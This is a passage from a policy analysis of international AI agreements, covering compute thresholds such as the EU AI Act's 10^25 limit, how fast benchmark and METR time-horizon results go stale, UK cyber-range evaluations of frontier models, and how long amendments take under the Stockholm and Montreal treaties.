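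The factor of three is an average over language models up to 2023, and it may be too low for 2026. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the dangerous model would fit under the notification limit after about two years and seven months. Progress is also uneven. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A single invention like that could use up almost two years of a threshold's safety margin, measured at the threefold rate, with hardly any warning.

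Computation after training is a separate problem. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹³ operations to write a thousand tokens. Working through a million tokens on a hard problem takes a thousand times as many. Models often do better when they can reason for longer, but none of the extra computation counts towards a training limit, because it changes no parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that this trend could weaken their agreement if governments delay it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that experts disagree about whether a threshold should include such computation at all. Including it would be awkward because a developer cannot know before release how long customers will run a model.

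The November 2025 proposal covers further training of an existing model, but its ban applies to each run separately. Eleven runs of 9 × 10²² operations would add almost 10²⁴ operations to a model's training without any run breaking the 10²³ limit. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse the later ones. It is simpler to add up all the training a model has received, as the European Union does.

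Scher and colleagues would have states ban research on more efficient training, so that compute thresholds go out of date more slowly. States would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If the ban held, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations in 2035 would be about as capable as one trained with the same number in 2025. But a government that dislikes listing three dangerous capabilities is unlikely to prefer banning a field of research.

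The research ban also reintroduces a list, because runs above 10²² operations could use only training techniques that the agreement's technical body had approved. Before adding a technique to the list, the body would have to judge how much more capable the technique would make models.

### The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act has included a compute threshold since its adoption in 2024. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official online text, lists three ways a general-purpose model can enter the category "with systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Tests can show that the model has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Finally, the law presumes that the model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations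 to train it.

Under the article, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have improved. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if either extends the period. No national parliament has to ratify the change, and few treaties could have a faster procedure.

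The Commission has nevertheless not changed the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on a revision that September. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the official text of 27 July still gives 10²⁵, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by early December.

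The number now has greater legal consequences. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The delay may have something to do with a disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher, to spare their own companies. Another reason to raise it is that in April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ operations within months, so a category meant for the most advanced models was filling up with ordinary ones. But if the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, it should fall. It dates from 2023, and at a threefold efficiency gain each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²³ in December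 2026. DeepSeek-V3 was near the state of the art in August 2025 and was already below the EU's threshold.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the compute threshold. A treaty on network intrusion would need to cover any system that can break into a network, however many better systems exist, so it would have to lower the threshold. Negotiators who set a threshold without agreeing on whether it should rise or fall would probably argue about that at the first revision.

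Counting also depends on access to the developer's records. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a letter of November 2026 in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. The formula for training compute is of little help to a regulator who cannot check the number of tokens.

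### Deciding where the threshold should move

It is hard to see how anyone could decide how far to move a threshold without evaluations. Even the threefold estimate depends on them, because it measures the compute needed to reach the same performance, and researchers have to test models to compare their performance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They regard models trained with around 10²² operations as harmless because such models have appeared harmless so far, and they would have the technical body test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to learn whether the limits need to change.

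A treaty could lower its threshold on a fixed schedule, say by two thirds every year, so that no one would need to test anything before each step. But if the true gain were sixfold a year rather than the threefold the schedule assumes, the threshold would be 16 times too high after four years, and only tests could reveal the error.

So evaluation still has a role, but a less demanding one. An existing limit of 10²⁴ operations stays in force while experts argue over whether to move it, whereas no controls apply to a capability while they argue over whether to list it in an annex. An out-of-date test therefore leaves the limit somewhat wrong, but in a listing procedure it can leave no control at all. The drawback is that the limit restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones from the first day.

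The less often the limit is revised, the more wrong it becomes. In one earlier proposal, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest it might need revising every couple of months. If compute efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 17 per cent in two months, 67 per cent in a year and 99 per cent in four years. With yearly reviews, the parties could set the limit moderately below the dangerous level, but with a Stockholm-style review every four years they would have to set it 81 times lower than that level, which would put many harmless models over the limit.

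### Duties first, lists later

A framework convention avoids choosing a capability or a number at the start. Villalobos and Maas write that such a treaty normally has clauses that state its objectives, set broad commitments, and create the bodies to carry the work forward, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat. An AI convention could, for example, set up a scientific body and oblige its parties to control dangerous systems, but leave the choice of systems to a later protocol on safety and evaluation.

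Villalobos and Maas connect this approach to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge's work on the control of technology. Early in a technology's development, people know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to change. A convention lets governments commit early and specify the details later, whereas a detailed treaty drafted in a hurry might fix bad rules in place for decades. A convention might also bring rival groups of states into one treaty, since American allies interested in model safety and poorer countries interested in sharing AI's benefits could all sign something broad.

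The record of other conventions is discouraging, as Villalobos and Maas acknowledge:

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Gap between entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Protection of the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

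The ozone case shows that the framework form does not itself cause the delay. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, and that the deadlock remains when they negotiate the protocols. If so, a government that proposes a framework convention because it cannot get agreement on an AI annex may only be postponing the same dispute.

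Villalobos and Maas would reduce the delay by naming the protocols in the convention itself, perhaps with deadlines for negotiating them. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues had already listed nine possible protocols in a similar proposal. The EU's experience with technical standards suggests that deadlines may not help much. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked European standards bodies in May 2023 to write detailed standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because of these delays. The delays occurred even though the EU has its own courts and a permanent executive, which an AI convention would lack.

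Leaving the list to national regulators would be quicker, because each could revise its own rules without waiting for a protocol. But the lists would differ, and a developer could train its model in the country with the shortest one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a partial remedy from Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify whether each country's regulation met common standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The restrictions would put pressure on governments that want access to large markets, but would hardly stop people from downloading free model weights. The organisation would also have to update its standards, so it would take on part of the listing problem.

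A broad treaty can also leave out the activities that matter most. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. Villalobos and Maas object that the convention makes exceptions for private actors, national security and work done before a system's release. Developers may discover a dangerous capability during that pre-release work.

Recent diplomacy has also focused on institutions. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the November letter asked the EU to support it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition. A government that rejects binding limits might still join a body that only monitors and advises, so starting with institutions may be the most that governments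 can agree on for now.

Villalobos and Maas go further, proposing a convention that would include verification from the outset. The possible prohibitions they mention include one on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. Before a regulator could enforce it, someone would have to decide how long a plan must be to count, and then test whether a given system can carry out a plan of that length.

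## How quickly evaluation results lose their force

Even a treaty built on compute thresholds would need tests of AI models to set those thresholds, so all four options depend to some extent on how long an evaluation result stays useful. A result can lose its force in three ways. The benchmark can become saturated, developers can release models that do better than the tested one, or better tools and prompts can reveal more ability in the same model.

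### Saturated benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to find out how common saturation is. They started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports from large AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, kept those used in at least five reports, and added others from the research literature. All 60 use text only and have a reasonably current leaderboard.

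In their definition, a benchmark is saturated when its scores can't reliably tell the best models apart and those models are close to the highest score anyone has reached. They turn this into an index between 0 and 1. Let s₁ be the best model's score, s₅ the fifth-best model's score and n the number of questions. The statistical error in the gap between the two scores is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].

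Dividing the gap by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and the index is e^(−R²). If the gap is small compared with the error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth scores 88 per cent. The error is about 9.5 percentage points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84. In the study, an index of at least 0.7 counts as "high" and one of at least 0.9 as "very high". If the fifth model had scored 72 per cent, the index would have been 0.05.

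By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high.

The count of 29 probably depends on the study's formula for statistical error. The usual formula divides by n, but the study divides by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. In the example above, the usual formula gives an error of about two points and an index of 0.03 instead of 0.84. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from most to least saturated changed little. The usual formula always gives a smaller error, so it would lower every index and probably the count as well.

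The index also doesn't reflect how high the scores are. If five models all scored about 30 per cent, the benchmark would look saturated even though none of them had mastered the task. The study calls this stagnation, and a new kind of model can end it. A treaty committee would need to know how high the scores were, because near-perfect scores suggest that the capability exists, while a cluster at 30 per cent does not.

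Benchmarks often saturate early. Among those released in the previous two years, 42.9 per cent were already saturated, compared with 54.5 per cent of those more than five years old. The difference between the age groups is not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the factors together. The figure for old benchmarks may also be too low, because the study left out benchmarks without current leaderboards, some of which were probably abandoned because they were saturated. The figure for new benchmarks is more worrying for a conference that meets every two years, because about four in ten of the widely used benchmarks released since its last meeting might no longer separate the best models.

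The researchers also tested several features that people expect to keep a benchmark useful for longer:

| Feature | Finding | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | No less saturation than with public ones | Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private |
| Written answers instead of multiple choice | No meaningful difference | The two groups were of similar age and size, so this is fairly solid |
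| Several languages | Less saturation | These benchmarks averaged 33 months old, against 49 for English-only ones, which may explain it |
| Questions chosen by experts | Less saturation at comparable ages | The groups still differed in age |
| More questions | Less saturation | Partly built into the formula, since more questions reduce the error |
| Fewer citations | No significant link once age is taken into account | Citations are a rough measure of how often developers use a benchmark |

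The finding on secret questions matters most for governments, which keep many of their tests of dangerous abilities private. Akhtar and colleagues sensibly advise against relying on secrecy alone, but four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. They also recommend larger tests, regular replacement of questions, and retirement rules that a benchmark's designers write before it becomes saturated, all of which would suit a treaty body well.

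In their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that static lists of benchmarks in governance "may be especially vulnerable", because officials often can't update them as fast as the benchmarks go stale. They consider a saturated benchmark with known faults the worst case, since it gives false confidence that the question is settled. The researchers found documented problems, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks.

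### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tracks how fast new models overtake old ones using a measure with a natural unit, the length of task that a model can complete. A count of saturated benchmarks doesn't show this speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR first pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the recorded length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, along with software that lets it use tools, and runs each task six times. That makes about 1,000 runs. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

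p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50 per cent time horizon", the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model would succeed on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies between four-hour tasks and isn't 50% on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A committee could therefore learn little about any particular task from a claim that GPT-5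 "can do two-hour tasks".

When METR published its first estimates in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. An increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is about five doublings, or one every four months. This is only a rough check because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, but it agrees reasonably well with METR's 3.6-month estimate.

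### Why the measurement is getting harder

METR needed new tasks because its test was becoming saturated. In a report on its work to February, METR (2026) said that people could finish most of the original tasks within eight hours. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Five weeks later, METR added a notice to the chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

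Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. To time three people on a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for three working weeks, and some of them might fail. By January, METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks longer than eight hours in its suite, to 31, mainly, it said, to narrow the error margins. It had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

Even so, the upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on older ones. The best models fail few tasks on a nearly saturated test, so small choices in the analysis can change their results a lot.

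Some of the new tasks have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show improvement but don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

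METR's figure of 3.6 months applies to tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures in 2024, around the time developers released the first reasoning models, but cautioned that progress on work that is harder to check might not have sped up as much. Network intrusion is mostly easy to check, because the model either reaches the protected server or doesn't. Persuasion and political manipulation are harder to check, so a committee that applied METR's figure to them would be guessing.

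### Challenges to the trend

The length of a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so doublings of task length do not all represent the same amount of progress. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the latest part, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025 and, for longer tasks, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to what METR assumed.

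The human times are uncertain too, but METR treats them as exact, even where few people attempted a task or nobody finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

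An error in the horizons matters less to a treaty than an error in the doubling time. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, models would reach a given level about 1.2 doublings earlier or later than the chart implies. At the current rate that is just over four months, which is short compared with a Stockholm-style review. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible source of bias in the doubling time that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, recent models are better than they appear, and the true doubling time is shorter than 3.6 months.

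Ramez Naam disputes the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares METR-style estimates with data on how well AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He requires 80 per cent success instead of 50, and converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. For the same models, his converted estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's. His estimate for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

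The gap is too large to ignore, and OpenAI has itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. But using an 80 per cent success threshold exaggerates the gap. METR fits a single two-parameter curve, so, as METR (2026) noted in January, an improvement on hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the measured 80 per cent horizon. Real work can also include requests that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would fall short of 80 per cent.

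An 80 per cent success rate is the wrong standard for a list of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, while an employer wants an assistant that nearly always succeeds. Naam's evidence on growth is more relevant, since slower progress on messy work would let findings about such work last longer. That evidence covers only four months at one company, so it can't replace METR's trend, but it is enough to make applying that trend to everything unsafe.

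### The UK institute's simulated networks

Tests of network intrusion show the same speed, and they measure something closer to what a treaty would list. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built a series of harder networks with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

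AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had broken into the range in every completed run. The range had stronger defences than the April network and no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault, in 11 out of 11. The range had taken five months to build, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

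The conditions favoured the models. AISI had the safeguards switched off, no defenders opposed them, and a set-up error gave them more initial access than the testers intended. The result still gives OpenAI's September finding about Astra some of the outside confirmation that a treaty committee would ask for, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with the released product, or that the models would beat an alert security team.

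An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same network. A committee that had seen only those failures might have recorded that AI could not break into a hardened network, and the next generation of models would have proved it wrong. The report on the hardest network came eight months after the first success on the small one, less than the year between meetings of the Stockholm committee.

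Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, provides a second comparison of the same two generations in its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On its tests with real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Some negative findings therefore still held for the newer model, but a committee would have had no reliable way to tell beforehand which ones would.

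These comparisons mostly reflect better models. It is less clear how much an existing model gains from better tools and prompts, because separating the two effects requires retesting an old model with new tools. Before the main test, METR's staff choose the software that connects the model to its tools and adjust it to remove failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards they check whether the model had a large enough token budget to finish. A horizon published in 2025 therefore describes a model with the tools and token budget of 2025. If someone later finds a better combination, the model's real horizon was longer than the published one.

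### What a delay does to the numbers

The formula behind the safety margins also gives the growth during a delay. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months. Chlorpyrifos took 40 months to go from screening to listing. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is 40 / 3.6 = 11.1 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 2,200. The table shows the growth factors for this delay and for a six-month procedure, using four estimates of the doubling time. The middle two estimates are from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), converted here from days to months.

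| Period of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 1.8 times | About 50 times |
| 2024 | 6.1 months | 2 times | About 100 times |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 2.6 times | About 500 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 3.2 times | About 2,200 times |

Shortening the procedure makes far more difference than refining the estimate. Over six months, the slowest and fastest rates in the table differ by less than a factor of two, but over 40 months they differ by a factor of more than 40. Over 40 months, even a 10 per cent change in doubling time, the amount by which ErnestScribbler's moved, has a large effect. If the true doubling time were 10 per cent longer than 3.6 months, the growth factor would be about 1,100, and if it were 10 per cent shorter, about 5,200.

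These numbers illustrate the effect of a delay and are not forecasts. Multiplying a 27-hour horizon by 2,200 gives about 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work, by March 2030. No one has timed a person on a task that long, and it is unclear what success on it would mean. The rate may also change again. The post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived by November, though it still could. Another analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

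A horizon 2,200 times as long would not make AI 2,200 times as dangerous, either. What a committee needs to know is when some model will first reach the level that the danger requires. If the best model's horizon is h and the dangerous task takes a person H hours, the time left is

d × log₂(H / h).

With h at 27 hours, the formula gives the following:

| Length of the dangerous task | Time left if d is 3.6 months | Time left if d is 7 months |
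|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 3 months | 6 months |
| 100 hours | 7 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 hours | 19 months | 36 months |

In all six cases, the negative finding would expire before a 40-month review ended, even for a task that would take one person six months of full-time work and even if AI progressed at the slower, historical rate. The calculation uses the 50 per cent horizon, so the finding would expire sooner for an attacker who accepts a lower success rate. The estimate is rough, because a real intrusion can be easier or harder for AI than its length suggests. A six-month procedure would finish in time in four cases, and a fifth is too close to call.

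### Testing the same claim again

The most direct way to learn how long findings last would be to write down a set of claims, test them repeatedly, and record when each one fails. Few of the researchers in Iacono's audit did anything like this. METR's chart is a partial exception because it covers many models tested on similar tasks, but it tracks a general ability, and METR changes the tasks when they become too easy.

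Suppose several national institutes agreed in January 2027 on 50 negative claims, such as "no AI system can break into this network", and tested each one every three months. If 20 of the 50 had failed after a year, 60 per cent would remain. At a constant rate, half would have failed after about 16 months, and only 18 per cent would last 40 months. These figures are invented, but with real ones treaty drafters could measure how long each kind of claim lasts, which they cannot do now. Claims about intrusion might fail within months while claims about biology lasted for years, in which case one review period for the whole annex would be a mistake.

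Such a study could also separate the causes of ageing in evaluation results. The institutes would run every new model with a fixed set of tools to show the effect of better models, and run an old model with each new set of tools to show the effect of better tools. An old model with published weights would be the safest choice. The institutes would also have to keep the test unchanged, even after it became very easy, because they could not measure how long a claim holds if it changed along with the test.

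METR says one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so one team testing thirty notable models a year in sequence would need at least 30 to 60 weeks. Several institutes could divide the work and skip models that score well below the current best. The first useful results would come within a year, long before a Stockholm-style committee could finish reviewing its first proposal.

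## How quickly treaty lists can be changed

A proposal takes time to become a binding rule because experts gather evidence, finished work waits for the next meeting, governments disagree, and decisions take effect only some time after the vote. These delays overlap, since a committee that meets once a year can collect data between meetings, but they need different remedies. Extra meetings would shorten the wait between meetings, for instance, but wouldn't persuade a government that has decided to object.

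### The spread of Stockholm durations

Six chemicals reviewed under the Stockholm Convention took between 48 and 145 months to go from screening to a binding rule. Most of the dates below come from the meeting history in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *18th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2022) and from the depositary's record, the United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*.

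| Chemical | Expert review after screening | Wait for the Conference | From vote to binding rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endosulfan | 24 months | 6 | 18 | 48 |
| UV-328 | 20 | 8 | 21 | 49 |
| Chlorpyrifos | 32 | 8 | 19 | 59 |
| Methoxychlor | 27 | 16 | 21 | 64 |
| PFHxS | 24 | 32 | 17 | 73 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 118 | 8 | 19 | 145 |

The last stage hardly varies in length, while the expert review took from 20 to 118 months. Even if the experts had needed no time, these listings would still have taken two to four years. The totals also leave out the months before screening. According to the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *UV-328 Risk Management Evaluation*, Switzerland proposed UV-328 in May 2020, eight months before the committee screened it.

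Before proposing to list medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, the UK government expected assessment, discussion and listing to take four to five years. The vote to list them came roughly on that schedule, in May 2025, but the listing does not bind any party until December 2026.

The committee spent ten years on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, and missing evidence explains only the early part of that time. According to the Stockholm Convention's file, the committee passed the chemicals at screening in 2006 and began a draft risk profile. In 2007 it found the information insufficient and asked for more data on toxicity. By 2010 the members had a draft but could not agree on its conclusion, so they kept two, one that global action was warranted and one that the evidence was inadequate. Both were still in the draft a year later. By then the members disagreed about how to apply the treaty's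 test of harm, and in 2012 they set up a working group to discuss it. They adopted the profile in 2015 and recommended listing in September 2016. The UK government dates a ban on these chemicals to 2000.

After ten years, the committee had still not settled the exemptions. It recommended listing "with or without specific exemptions" (IISD, 2016), and the Conference then allowed nine kinds of use, including leather treatment and tubes for outdoor decoration bulbs.

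Members also disagreed about endosulfan, but they voted at each stage and finished in two years. The comparison makes voting look slightly more effective than it is, because endosulfan is a single pesticide and the paraffins are a large and varied group of molecules. Still, a vote could have ended the dispute over what the test meant, whereas more data probably would not have.

### Waiting for the next meeting

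Reviewers use little of the year between committee meetings. In October 2023, the committee adopted the risk profile for chlorpyrifos and the secretariat then asked for information on controls, according to the Stockholm Convention's log of official letters. The secretariat sent out a draft evaluation on 26 February 2024 and took comments until 8 April. The committee adopted the evaluation in September. Governments and companies had six weeks to comment during a stage that lasted 11 months. The drafters needed time before and after the comment period, but a committee that could meet whenever a draft was ready might finish such a stage in about six months.

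New evidence can also arrive during the procedure. In January 2022, the committee refused to wait for a British toxicity test on fish before proceeding with Dechlorane Plus. At the September meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a British observer reported that the test was complete, and the committee recommended the listing that week.

The Conference causes a different kind of wait, because parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page. The committee recommended listing methoxychlor in late January 2022, less than five months before the Conference met that June. The next meeting was in May 2023, so missing the deadline by a few weeks probably delayed the decision on methoxychlor by 11 months. The wait for PFHxS was even longer because the pandemic pushed the Conference's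 face-to-face session from 2021 to June 2022.

Special sessions would help only to a limited extent, because parties cannot vote on a proposal until it has circulated for six months. UNEP's *Rules of Procedure*, a joint booklet for the chemicals conventions, provides for an extraordinary Conference within 90 days once a third of the parties support the request. In a treaty with 186 parties, that means 62 governments.

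### After the vote

A listing under the Stockholm Convention binds most parties one year after the depositary's notice, but no rule fixes how soon the notice must follow the vote. The gap was three and a half months for the nine chemicals that the Conference listed in May 2009, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database, and nine and a half months for the three it listed in May 2023. The notice for chlorpyrifos, in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), is dated 16 December 2025, seven months after the vote. The listing therefore takes effect on 16 December 2026, about two months later than if the notice had followed the vote as quickly as it did for PFHxS.

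Much of that gap looks avoidable. The Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, shares a secretariat with the Stockholm Convention, and the parties to both met during the same two weeks of spring 2025. The United Nations, as depositary, gave notice of the new Rotterdam listings that July in *Amendments to Annex III* (2025). The Stockholm decisions were longer, with pages of exemptions to check in six languages, but it seems unlikely that this took five extra months.

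The year after the notice is more useful, because governments need some of it to change their own laws. Six parties declined at least one of the 2023 listings, according to the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025). The United Kingdom declined all three, and the European Union, Norway and Ethiopia declined only UV-328. A party can opt out without opposing a listing. The EU, for example, had already restricted UV-328 itself. When the EU was preparing to join the treaty, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2003) provided for opting out whenever EU law would not be ready within the year.

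Parties that opt in can take longer. South Korea accepted the 2023 listings in April 2026, and they took effect there on 28 July, according to the United Nations' *Republic of Korea* (2026). That was 17 months after they took effect for most other parties and more than three years after the vote.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a listed ozone-depleting substance without ratification. The treaty requires proposals for such an "adjustment" to be circulated six months before the meeting (*Montreal Protocol*). If consensus fails, parties can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. It then binds every party, with no opt-out, six months after the depositary circulates the decision (International Environmental Agreements Database, *Adjustments to Annex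 E of the Montreal Protocol*).

Parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, as the date they would bind everyone. With the six months of circulation before the vote, the process takes at least 14 months from proposal to binding rule.

In September 2007 the parties used the same procedure to bring forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), gases used in refrigeration, by about ten years. According to *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*, they started with six competing proposals and agreed on one text in a five-day meeting. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007), which contains the decision, cites the assessments that the treaty requires at regular intervals, so the parties did not have to start a scientific review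 when the proposals arrived.

The fast procedure doesn't cover new substances. To control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many of the older gases, the parties needed a full amendment. They adopted it in Kigali on 15 October 2016, seven years after the first proposals. The United Nations' *Adoption of Amendment* gives 1 January 2019 as the earliest date it could enter into force, provided that 20 parties had ratified it. The amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. An AI treaty that copied these procedures could lower a compute threshold in a little over a year but would take much longer to list a new capability.

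### Nerve agents and the Chemical Weapons Convention

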